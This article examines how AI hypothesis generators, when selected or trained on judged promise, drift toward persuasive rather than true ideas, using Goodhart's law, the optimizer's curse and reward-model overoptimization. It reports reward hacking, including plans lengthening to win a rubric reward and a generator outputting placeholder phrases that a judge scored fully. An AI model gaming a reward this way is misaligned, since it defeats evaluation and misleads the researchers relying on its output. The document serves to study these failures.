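# Hypothesis generators optimized to seem promising rather than to be true

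## What hypothesis generators are selected for

A hypothesis generator is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that proposes research ideas or claims for someone to test. Given a research question and some recent papers, it can write dozens of hypotheses within minutes. In *A Survey of AI Scientists*, Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025) divide automated research into six stages, with idea generation between the literature review and the preparation of experiments. According to them, the first system to go from idea to finished paper appeared in 2024.

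Nobody has the time or money to test every hypothesis, so developers have to choose among them before knowing which are true. They choose based on how novel, plausible, feasible or important a reader finds each one. Repeatedly selecting hypotheses this way, and in some cases retraining the generator to produce more like them, may shift its output toward ideas that are persuasive but less likely to hold up when tested.

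### How a language model produces candidates

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. The draws are partly random, so running the same prompt a hundred times yields a hundred somewhat different hypotheses. The model learns the probabilities from a very large amount of text, so a probable continuation is roughly one that resembles what people have written in similar contexts. Later training rewards helpful answers, and correct answers to problems with known solutions. None of this training directly checks whether an untested claim is true.

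Generators can still produce many true hypotheses, even when they are selected for truth only indirectly. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, asked Claude and GPT models for claims about two public tables of machine-learning results. They allowed only claims that the tables could show to be true or false. On one table, 11% of all candidate hypotheses were true (the base rate), while 79% of Claude Sonnet's raw claims from a single prompt were true (its precision). The setting probably favors the model, since researchers have written a lot about how neural networks behave. Still, a generator's raw output can be far better than guesswork, and any account of what goes wrong later has to start from that fact.

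Developers also steer the output. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) sorts the methods into families. Retrieval puts related papers into the prompt, which grounds the output but tends to keep it close to well-covered topics. Prompts can assign the model a role or forbid the obvious solution. Search methods keep several candidates at once, revise them and drop the weak ones. Some systems run several models that criticize one another's proposals, and others train the generator further. Revising or dropping a candidate requires some signal about which version is better, so candidates are often judged long before there is a finished list.

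### Where judgment enters

Here, a judge is a person or model that scores or compares ideas before anyone tests them, and an idea's judged promise is the score the judge gives it. The judge may be a scientist on a panel, a language model prompted to rate novelty from 1 to 10, or a reward model. Developers train a reward model to predict judgments or outcomes, then use its scores to train another model.

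A system can judge candidates at three points. One is filtering, which means discarding those that fall below some bar. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, which filters ideas in one of its two versions. This version writes each idea with an experimental plan and its own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, then searches a database of papers and discards any idea that is too similar to existing work.

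Ranking orders the surviving candidates so that a limited budget goes to those at the top. In the simplest form of ranking, a system generates several candidates and keeps one. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) had a model write ten ideas for each research question, then prompted the same model to pick the most novel. Google's Co-Scientist instead compares hypotheses in pairs in a tournament and ranks them by Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses.

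Training on the scores also changes what the generator will write next time. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which a training program samples outputs from the model, gives each one a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the better-rewarded ones more probable.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Meta in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They used language models to extract a research goal from each of several thousand published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for that goal should meet. The generator wrote plans without seeing the requirements. A frozen copy of the same model, which could see them, checked each plan, and the reward was based mainly on the share of requirements met. Machine-learning experts who had no part in the training preferred the trained model's plans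 to the original model's for 70% of the goals. This is a real gain, but only in how promising the plans seemed to judges, because nobody carried them out.

The earlier *LDC* (2024) used reinforcement learning to tune an idea generator for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, and reported a trade-off between novelty and feasibility as the weight on novelty increased.

### Why a judgment stands in for the truth

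The outcome of an idea is what people learn by testing it or carrying it out. That outcome usually doesn't exist yet when a system filters, ranks or trains. How long it takes depends on the field. The AI Scientist, which works in machine learning, limits each experiment to an hour or two, but an experiment on living cells can take months and a clinical trial can take years.

Reinforcement learning makes the wait for results a bigger problem because it needs a score for every output it samples. The training data that Goel and colleagues built includes 6,872 machine-learning research goals, and their method scores a group of plans for each. They say the ideal way to evaluate a plan would be to carry it out and look at the results, but that this is too slow and expensive. For medicine they add an ethical objection, because many of the plans produced early in training would be bad.

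So developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the one they want. The proxy can be very simple. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) sets out a reward meant "to address the absence of ground truth" in idea generation. The program retrieves papers related to a proposed idea, measures how dissimilar the idea is from them, and converts the result into a score $S$ from 0 to 10. The total reward for an output $o$ is

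$$R(o) = R_{\text{format}}(o) + \mathbb{I}(S > 5),$$

where the first term checks the layout and the second equals 1 if the score exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the idea would work. A false idea that lies far from the literature earns as much as a true one at the same distance.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate parts of research, centers its discussion of idea generation on the difference between novelty-as-judged, where a panel rates an idea as new and interesting, and novelty-as-valid, where testing shows the idea to be new and true. Most generators are optimized for novelty-as-judged, and their developers hope that novelty-as-valid will follow. The survey examined 24 working systems in detail and found a reported method for checking novelty in only nine (38%). That count is rough,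 because a second coder who labeled a sample of ten systems agreed with the first on the novelty method only 60% of the time.

By their count, nine systems used feedback from results to decide what to do next, but only one, CAMEO, based that decision on a measurement from outside the system. CAMEO is a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents.

Ding and colleagues also point out that a thousand proposals may each look new against the literature and still be variations on a handful of templates. Scoring ideas one at a time cannot detect this. It requires measuring the whole set, a step few generators include.

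Some fields mostly avoid this problem. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check each step of a proof, and a program can confirm that a proposed object has the property claimed for it. Some benchmarks also withhold a published finding and score whether a generator can rediscover it. These benchmarks do check correctness, but as Ding and colleagues observe, they work only where someone has already made the discovery. The hypotheses people most want from a generator are new ones that nobody can test straight away, and no such check is available for these when they are proposed.

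### Approval as the measure of success

The AI Scientist shows that approval can be the measure of success even for a system that runs its own experiments. It writes the code, runs the tests, plots the results and drafts a manuscript, so each idea ends with some kind of outcome. Yet Lu and colleagues describe blind peer review as "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of the system's work, and their headline result comes from peer review.

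With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three AI-generated manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the first manuscript, but the team withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-generated submission.

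The workshop's standard was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own review concluded that none of the three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference. People had also chosen the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit the papers.

Passing peer review is decent evidence that a manuscript meets the standard researchers apply to one another. It is weaker evidence that the findings are true, because reviewers read the paper and seldom rerun the experiments.

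The system's internal measure of quality uses the same standard. Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer, a language model that writes five reviews and then makes a final decision, and tested it against past conferences' decisions to accept or reject papers. On papers from after the model's training data ended, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment on consistency. But it erred more toward acceptance, passing about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. Lu and colleagues then used this reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers get better as the underlying language models improve, where "better" means closer to what a conference would accept, as estimated by this lenient reviewer.

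### Three claims that need separating

Critics of these systems often run together three different claims:

1. Judged promise is a noisy guide to the outcome.
2. Selection exaggerates the noise.
3. Training can teach a generator to produce the noise.

The mildest of these is that judged promise is noisy. Hardly anyone disputes that, but how noisy it is remains an open question. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares the ratings of three language models with 25,139 ratings by scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, which means they explained at most about 12% of the variation. This only measures how well the models agree with scientists, whose ratings are themselves a proxy. A noisy guide can still be worth having if the alternative is to choose at random.

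Suppose someone scores a long list of hypotheses and picks the top ones, and each score is part merit and part luck. The top hypotheses got there partly through luck, so their scores overstate how good they are, though they may well be better than the rest. The overstatement grows with the length of the list, and it occurs even if the generator never changes and the judge is unbiased on average. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people optimize it.

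Training can teach a generator to exploit only the repeatable part of a judge's error. Random mistakes give it nothing to learn, but if the judge reliably overrates long answers, training will produce long answers. Goel and colleagues saw this in their early experiments, where plans grew much longer under the reward until the researchers imposed a length limit. They had expected this, partly because a longer plan touches more of the listed requirements and partly because language-model judges favor length. Reward hacking is the general name for raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

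One of these claims can hold where another fails, so evidence for one can't simply be counted as evidence for the others. When Yang and Shi had Sonnet draft thirty claims and keep ten in a separate step, precision on the same table rose from 79% to 83%. When they instead optimized the instructions and workflow around the generator for a language-model judge's ratings of novelty and quality, the ratings rose and precision fell by 46 to 68% for all three generators they tried. The fall comes from a single optimized workflow, and the procedure didn't change the models' parameters, so it suggests what training might do but doesn't test it directly.

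A hypothesis generator can learn to seem promising without intending to deceive. Salimi and colleagues trained a generator using a judge that compared each generated idea with the abstract of a real paper. During training, the generator began to output placeholder phrases instead of ideas. The judge, which had both the question and the abstract in its prompt, wrote out the missing idea in its reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and awarded full marks. Some sampled outputs happened to contain a placeholder, those outputs earned a reward, and the update made similar outputs more probable. Salimi and colleagues write that the generator did this "intentionally", but the training procedure gives no reason to think so. A generator could learn to write persuasive hypotheses in the same way, without representing the difference between persuading and being right.

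Philosophers of science distinguish discovering a hypothesis, or coming up with it, from justifying it, or giving evidence that it is true. Pursuit, the decision to spend effort on testing or developing the hypothesis, comes between the two. Ding and colleagues draw a similar distinction by asking separately whether a proposed idea is correct, new and worth pursuing. A judge scores a hypothesis at the pursuit stage, but readers easily mistake the score for a verdict on truth. An unlikely idea can be well worth a week of testing if it would matter a great deal were it true, so a judge who rates it highly may have been right to do so even if the test comes back negative.

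## Why choosing by judged promise overstates how good ideas are

The top scores on a list overstate how good those ideas are, by an amount that depends on how noisy the judge's scores are and how many ideas are on the list. A small statistical model is enough to calculate that amount.

Let $V$ be an idea's true quality, $e$ the judge's error and $J$ the judged promise, with

$$J = V + e.$$

We assume that $V$ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average idea on the list has quality 0. The error is also normal, with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and is independent of $V$, so the judge is no more generous to bad ideas than to good ones. The errors vary as much as the ideas' quality when $s=1$ and twice as much when $s=2$.

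Once the judge has given a score $J$, the probability that the idea's quality is $v$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(J-v)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The first factor is how common ideas of quality $v$ are. The second is how probable an error of exactly the size needed to bring such an idea to $J$ would be. Multiplying them and collecting the terms in $v$ gives another normal curve, whose mean is

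$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid J] = \frac{J}{1+s^2}.$$

At $s=1$, quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half the score. At $s=2$, the expected quality is a fifth of the score.

### The best of a hundred ideas

Now suppose a generator writes 100 ideas and the developers keep the one with the highest $J$. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of $J$ is $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. At $s=1$ the winner's score therefore averages $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$, and its quality averages half of that, about 1.8. The same calculation for other cases gives:

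| Ideas | Noise $s$ | Winner's $J$ | Winner's $V$ | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

Someone who took the score of 3.5 at face value would think they had found a one-in-five-thousand idea, but an idea of quality 1.8 is closer to one in 26. That is still a good result, since ideas picked at random have an average quality of 0. Even the noisier judge, whose winning score is five times too high, picks an idea better than about 87% of the list.

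A perfect judge would on average pick an idea of quality 2.51 from 100 ideas. For a noisy judge, that figure is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, which is also the correlation between its scores and quality. A judge with a correlation of 0.45 therefore gets 45% of the gain that a perfect judge would. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the best language model's judgments had a correlation of 0.35 with scientists' ratings. If a judge's scores correlated that well with true quality, its top pick from 100 ideas would have an average quality of about 0.9.

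Choosing from a longer list raises both the winner's quality and the amount by which its score overstates that quality. At $s=2$, going from 10 ideas to 1,000 adds about 0.8 to the winner's quality and about 3 to the overstatement. A developer who generates more ideas and watches only the top score will greatly overestimate the progress.

Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the recommended option will on average turn out worse than estimated. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives revised figures for a choice among three options, with estimation errors of standard deviation 1. If all three are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one unit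 apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three units apart, the average overstatement falls to 0.07.

The curse is therefore worst when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm. A list of variations on a few templates would be an example. The top score would look impressive, but almost any other proposal on the list would have done as well.

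In *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the mistake lies in reporting the winning estimate as though it hadn't been selected, not in the optimizer's decisions. He agrees with a reader that the winner's curse in auctions has a similar structure, in which the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and in the model above it amounts to dividing each score by $1+s^2$. If the judge is equally noisy about every idea, this corrects the expected qualities but doesn't change the ranking. If the noise varies, the ranking can change. Suppose an unusual hypothesis scores 3 from a judge who is very unsure about that kind of idea ($s=2$), and a familiar one scores 2 from a judge who knows the area well ($s=0.5$). Their expected qualities are 0.6 and 1.6, so the familiar hypothesis has the higher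 expected quality despite its lower score. The correction works against novel ideas, since judges are presumably noisiest about ideas unlike any they have seen. The idea with the higher expected quality is not necessarily the better one to test.

### When looking promising stops being evidence

Many hypotheses are either true or false. Suppose that 10% of a generator's ideas are true, close to the base rate of 11% in one of Yang and Shi's tables. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that their mean is 1 for true ideas and 0 for false ones, and that ideas scoring above 2 are tested.

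Of 1,000 ideas, 100 are true and 900 are false. About 16 of the true ideas and 20 of the false ones pass, or roughly 4% of the total. The judge has raised the share of true ideas from 10% to 44%, but most of the ideas it approves are still false.

Now suppose the generator gets better at presentation, which adds 1 to every idea's score without changing which ideas are true. The share that passes rises from about 4% to 19%. Fifty true ideas and 143 false ones now pass, so precision falls to 26%. A laboratory that could run only 36 tests, on ideas drawn at random from those that passed, would confirm about 9 hypotheses instead of 16.

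This damage is easy to undo by raising the bar from 2 to 3, which restores the original precision of 44%. A laboratory that always tested the top 4% would have been unaffected, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. Polish that varies at random from idea to idea is harder to correct. If it adds 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, a bar of 3 gives a precision of only 25%, because the variation adds noise to the judge's scores.

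In the worst of these cases, polish adds 1 to the scores of false ideas and nothing to those of true ones, so both groups have the same distribution of scores. Precision then falls to the base rate of 10%, whatever cutoff the laboratory chooses.

The likelihood ratio makes the difference between these cases plain. It is the probability that a true idea passes divided by the probability that a false one does:

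$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an idea that passes is true are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, and with no polish the ratio is about 7, so the odds become about 7 to 9, a probability of about 44%.

| Case | True ideas passing | False ideas passing | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
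|---|---|---|---|---|
| No polish, bar at 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 7.0 | 44% |
| All ideas gain 1, bar at 2 | 50% | 16% | 3.2 | 26% |
| All ideas gain 1, bar at 3 | 16% | 2.3% | 7.0 | 44% |
| Only false ideas gain 1, bar at 2 | 16% | 16% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Only false ideas gain 2, bar at 2 | 16% | 50% | 0.3 | 3% |

If true and false ideas are equally likely to look promising, then looking promising is not evidence that an idea is true. If false ideas are more likely to look promising, then looking promising counts against an idea, and the laboratory would do better to choose ideas to test at random.

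The ratio depends on how the ideas were produced, so it can't be determined from the proposal alone. Two generators could write the same hypothesis and receive the same score, yet that score could be strong evidence from one generator and worthless from the other. The pass rate doesn't reveal the ratio either, because it rises to 19% when every idea's score increases by 1 and to a similar 16% when only the false ideas' scores do. Someone has to test a sample of the ideas to tell these cases apart.

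This arithmetic assumes that true ideas look more promising than false ones before any polishing. The bar can only work if polishing preserves some of that advantage, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether real generators polish true and false ideas equally.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy breaks its link to the goal.

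The regressional variant is the effect in $J = V + e$, where selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid it. It is also the mildest variant, because in the normal model a higher score always means higher expected quality, so a developer still does best on average by picking the top-scoring idea.

In the extremal variant, selection picks ideas so far outside the ordinary range that the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The judge may have learned a rule that works only for ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently at the extremes. For example, a judge trained on typical research proposals might have learned that more technical detail means a better idea. That could be true of those proposals but false of one with ten times the detail.

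*Causal* failures come from acting on the proxy directly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn and makes the grades a worse measure of learning. Rewriting a proposal until it scores better is the same kind of act, and the polish in the worked example is an instance of it.

The adversarial variant requires a second party whose goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In this form, the metric's designer adds it to another agent's objective, and that agent finds a way to raise it that the designer hadn't considered. Training a generator on a judge's score fits this description closely, whether or not the generator has any intent.

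*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that the regressional variant belongs on the list, objecting that it "doesn't feel like something the original law was talking about" and that any definition wide enough to include it would be very broad. The objection has a point, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, and in the normal model the expected quality is $J/(1+s^2)$ at every score, however extreme. Selecting for high scores leaves that relationship unchanged and only increases the error from taking the scores at face value.

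*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Bayesian shrinkage corrects for regressional failure, given a decent estimate of $s$. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because ordinary cases may give no sign of it, so a correction worked out in advance may not hold.

### When the judge's errors have heavy tails

These conclusions depend on the normal distribution more than it might seem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of strong optimization depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal (the tail of the gap's distribution). They distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal.

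Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a pair of results about the simplest kind of selection, keeping everything that scores above a threshold $t$. They assume that quality and error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid J \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V],$$

so the very highest scorers are on average no better than ideas picked at random. If instead the error's tail is light enough (a normal distribution qualifies) and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected ideas grows without bound as the threshold rises.

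Suppose an idea scores 10. With normal errors and $s=1$, it could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or an average quality and an error of 10. The even split is about 70 billion times as probable, because under a normal curve one deviation of 10 is far rarer than two of 5. Suppose instead that the probability of an error falls only with the fourth power of its size. An error of 10 is then just 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while an idea of quality 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than an average one. Nearly every idea that scores 10 will then be an ordinary one that the judge greatly overrated.

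For a hypothesis generator, a heavy tail would mean that a small but not negligible share of proposals fool the judge completely. A short list may contain none of these, and selection then works as the normal model predicts, but a long search will find them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except in one ambiguous case where they gave a model random strings of text. They could not search every possible input, but the result is mildly reassuring about reward models for chat, though it is little evidence about judges of research ideas.

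Light-tailed errors are not enough if they depend on an idea's quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge who is exactly right about very good and very bad ideas, and unbiased but noisy about middling ones, those with quality $V$ between −1 and 1. An excellent idea gets a very high score only if it is that good, whereas a middling idea needs only a lucky error, so middling ideas outnumber excellent ones among the highest scores. They give the limiting quality of the selected ideas as 0, but the calculation seems to give 1, because the better middling ideas need slightly less luck. With either value, demanding higher scores eventually stops helping, even though the judge is unbiased at every level of quality and the errors are light-tailed.

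### Optimizing against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of these effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it compare pairs of answers to ordinary instructions and trained smaller proxy models on the comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

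The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-$n$ selection, where the proxy picks one answer out of $n$, the curve that fitted was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all of the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning they fitted a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. They had proposed the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

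Gao and colleagues also derive the shrinkage formula given earlier in this section. It implies that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal error, the gold score could only rise as the proxy rose. The gold score fell, so there must have been another kind of failure. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant, and suggest answer length as an example of a feature that predicts quality only up to a point. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the models they tested, and they likewise suspect that error and quality are not independent.

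In the normal model, choosing by judged promise beats choosing at random no matter how long the list gets. Gao and colleagues' curves show that, with a learned judge, this advantage can shrink and eventually reverse. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. Their formula also implies that periodically retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons would delay the decline but not remove the ordinary regressional loss, though they didn't test this.

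The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

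More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data limits the gain. They prove a ceiling on the average improvement $\Delta$ in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and $p$ is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that true rewards are normally distributed and independent across responses. For a perfect judge picking the best of 100, $K$ is about 3.6 and the ceiling is about 2.7, a little above the 2.51 in the first worked example.

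The ceiling rises slowly with extra data because $M$ sits inside a logarithm and a square root. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data part of the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on datasets of those sizes, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, and the best gold reward they could reach followed the predicted curve closely. With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among normal random draws using noisy comparisons, which is nearly the model this section began with.

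Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both measure how well a proxy predicts another model's preferences. Gao et al. acknowledge that their experiment leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people want. For untested hypotheses, this second gap is between a judge's approval and the truth. Collecting more judgments makes a reward model better at predicting the judge, so if the judge reliably prefers certain false ideas, the reward model will learn to score them highly too.

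## Features that make a hypothesis seem plausible without making it true

Training can exploit a judge's errors only when they repeat, so the features that matter are those that reliably raise a proposal's score whether or not it is true. Psychologists have looked for such features by adding irrelevant material to scientific texts and checking whether readers rate the texts higher. Their readers were people, but many generators use a language model as the judge, which has its own biases. Most of the experiments also asked how good or satisfying an explanation was, which is close to what a judge of hypotheses assesses but different from whether the explanation is true.

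### Irrelevant science and mathematics

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people judge others' knowledge less accurately than their own, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw versions that also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuits, which added nothing to either explanation.

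*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. The brain scans raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. They didn't impress the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the scans.

The finding that superfluous neuroscience makes bad explanations more appealing has held up fairly well. Michael, Newman and colleagues ran five replications with about 800 people in all (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013). Pooling these with the original data, they estimated that neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues confirmed the effect with college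 students (*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, 2015). Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, but Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that length and neuroscience raised satisfaction separately (*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, 2015).

Väth and colleagues ran an online study of 430 people, whose education ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings mostly among less expert participants. Ratings varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and bad explanations, so a study that uses only a few findings could easily mislead.

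Neuroscience might make explanations more convincing because readers like any appeal to a more fundamental science. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this idea by taking explanations from six sciences and adding a detail from the next more fundamental science. For example, they added a sentence about testosterone to an explanation of why male lizards bob their heads at other males. Experts confirmed that these details added nothing to the explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, 259 people rated explanations with the added detail 1.26 on average, and those without it 1.04. In social science, the explanations without the detail were rated higher.

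The quality of the explanation mattered much more. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a difference more than five times the effect of an irrelevant detail. However, among the participants recruited online, the detail raised the average for bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and for good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80, which narrowed the gap by about a third. This resembles the harmful kind of polish in the earlier arithmetic, which raises the scores of false ideas but not true ones. The undergraduates in the same study didn't show this pattern, and Väth and colleagues didn't find it either.

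The claim about fundamental science has much weaker support than the one about neuroscience. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, some using identical materials, that failed to reproduce it. FORRT's catalog of replications lists another failed attempt in its entry on *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. That attempt also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect the effect.

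The evidence that brain images make claims more persuasive has weakened. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that adding a picture of a brain to an article on detecting lies by brain scan raised readers' agreement with it by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people, and the estimate from all the data fell to 0.07, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. They suggest that the article's neuroscience language may already have swayed readers, leaving little for the picture to add. What participants were asked may also matter, since these experiments measured agreement while those on neuroscience language measured satisfaction. A feature could move a proposal up a ranking by raising its rating, even if it didn't make anyone believe the proposal.

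Meaningless mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, included an equation he had taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. People with degrees in the humanities and social sciences rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher, while those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These results come from a single experiment with two abstracts.

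Expertise seems to help people tell good explanations from bad ones, at least within their own field. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training. According to Väth and colleagues, the experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 in the 2016 study. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that prior beliefs also matter. People judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and rated the identical study poorly when it didn't.

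### Added detail

Relevant details can mislead too, because each one is another thing that has to be true. For any two claims $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(A).$$

People often judge a claim with an added detail more probable than the same claim without it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

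Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another experiment, with 115 people at a forecasting conference, avoids this problem because each forecaster saw only one version. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, and the average estimate for the combination was more than three times as high, though the combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone.

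The size of the effect depends on how the question is worded. When Tversky and Kahneman asked a question about heart attacks in numbers of people out of 100 instead of percentages, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25%. Judges of research proposals usually aren't asked for either. They rate the plausibility of one elaborate hypothesis at a time, which is closer to the forecasters' situation.

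### Simplicity and breadth

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, had people diagnose an imaginary alien that had two symptoms, which could be caused by one disease or by two separate diseases. People preferred the single disease, and many still did after learning how common the diseases were, unless the pair was much more probable. Clear enough information about the probabilities could overcome the preference.

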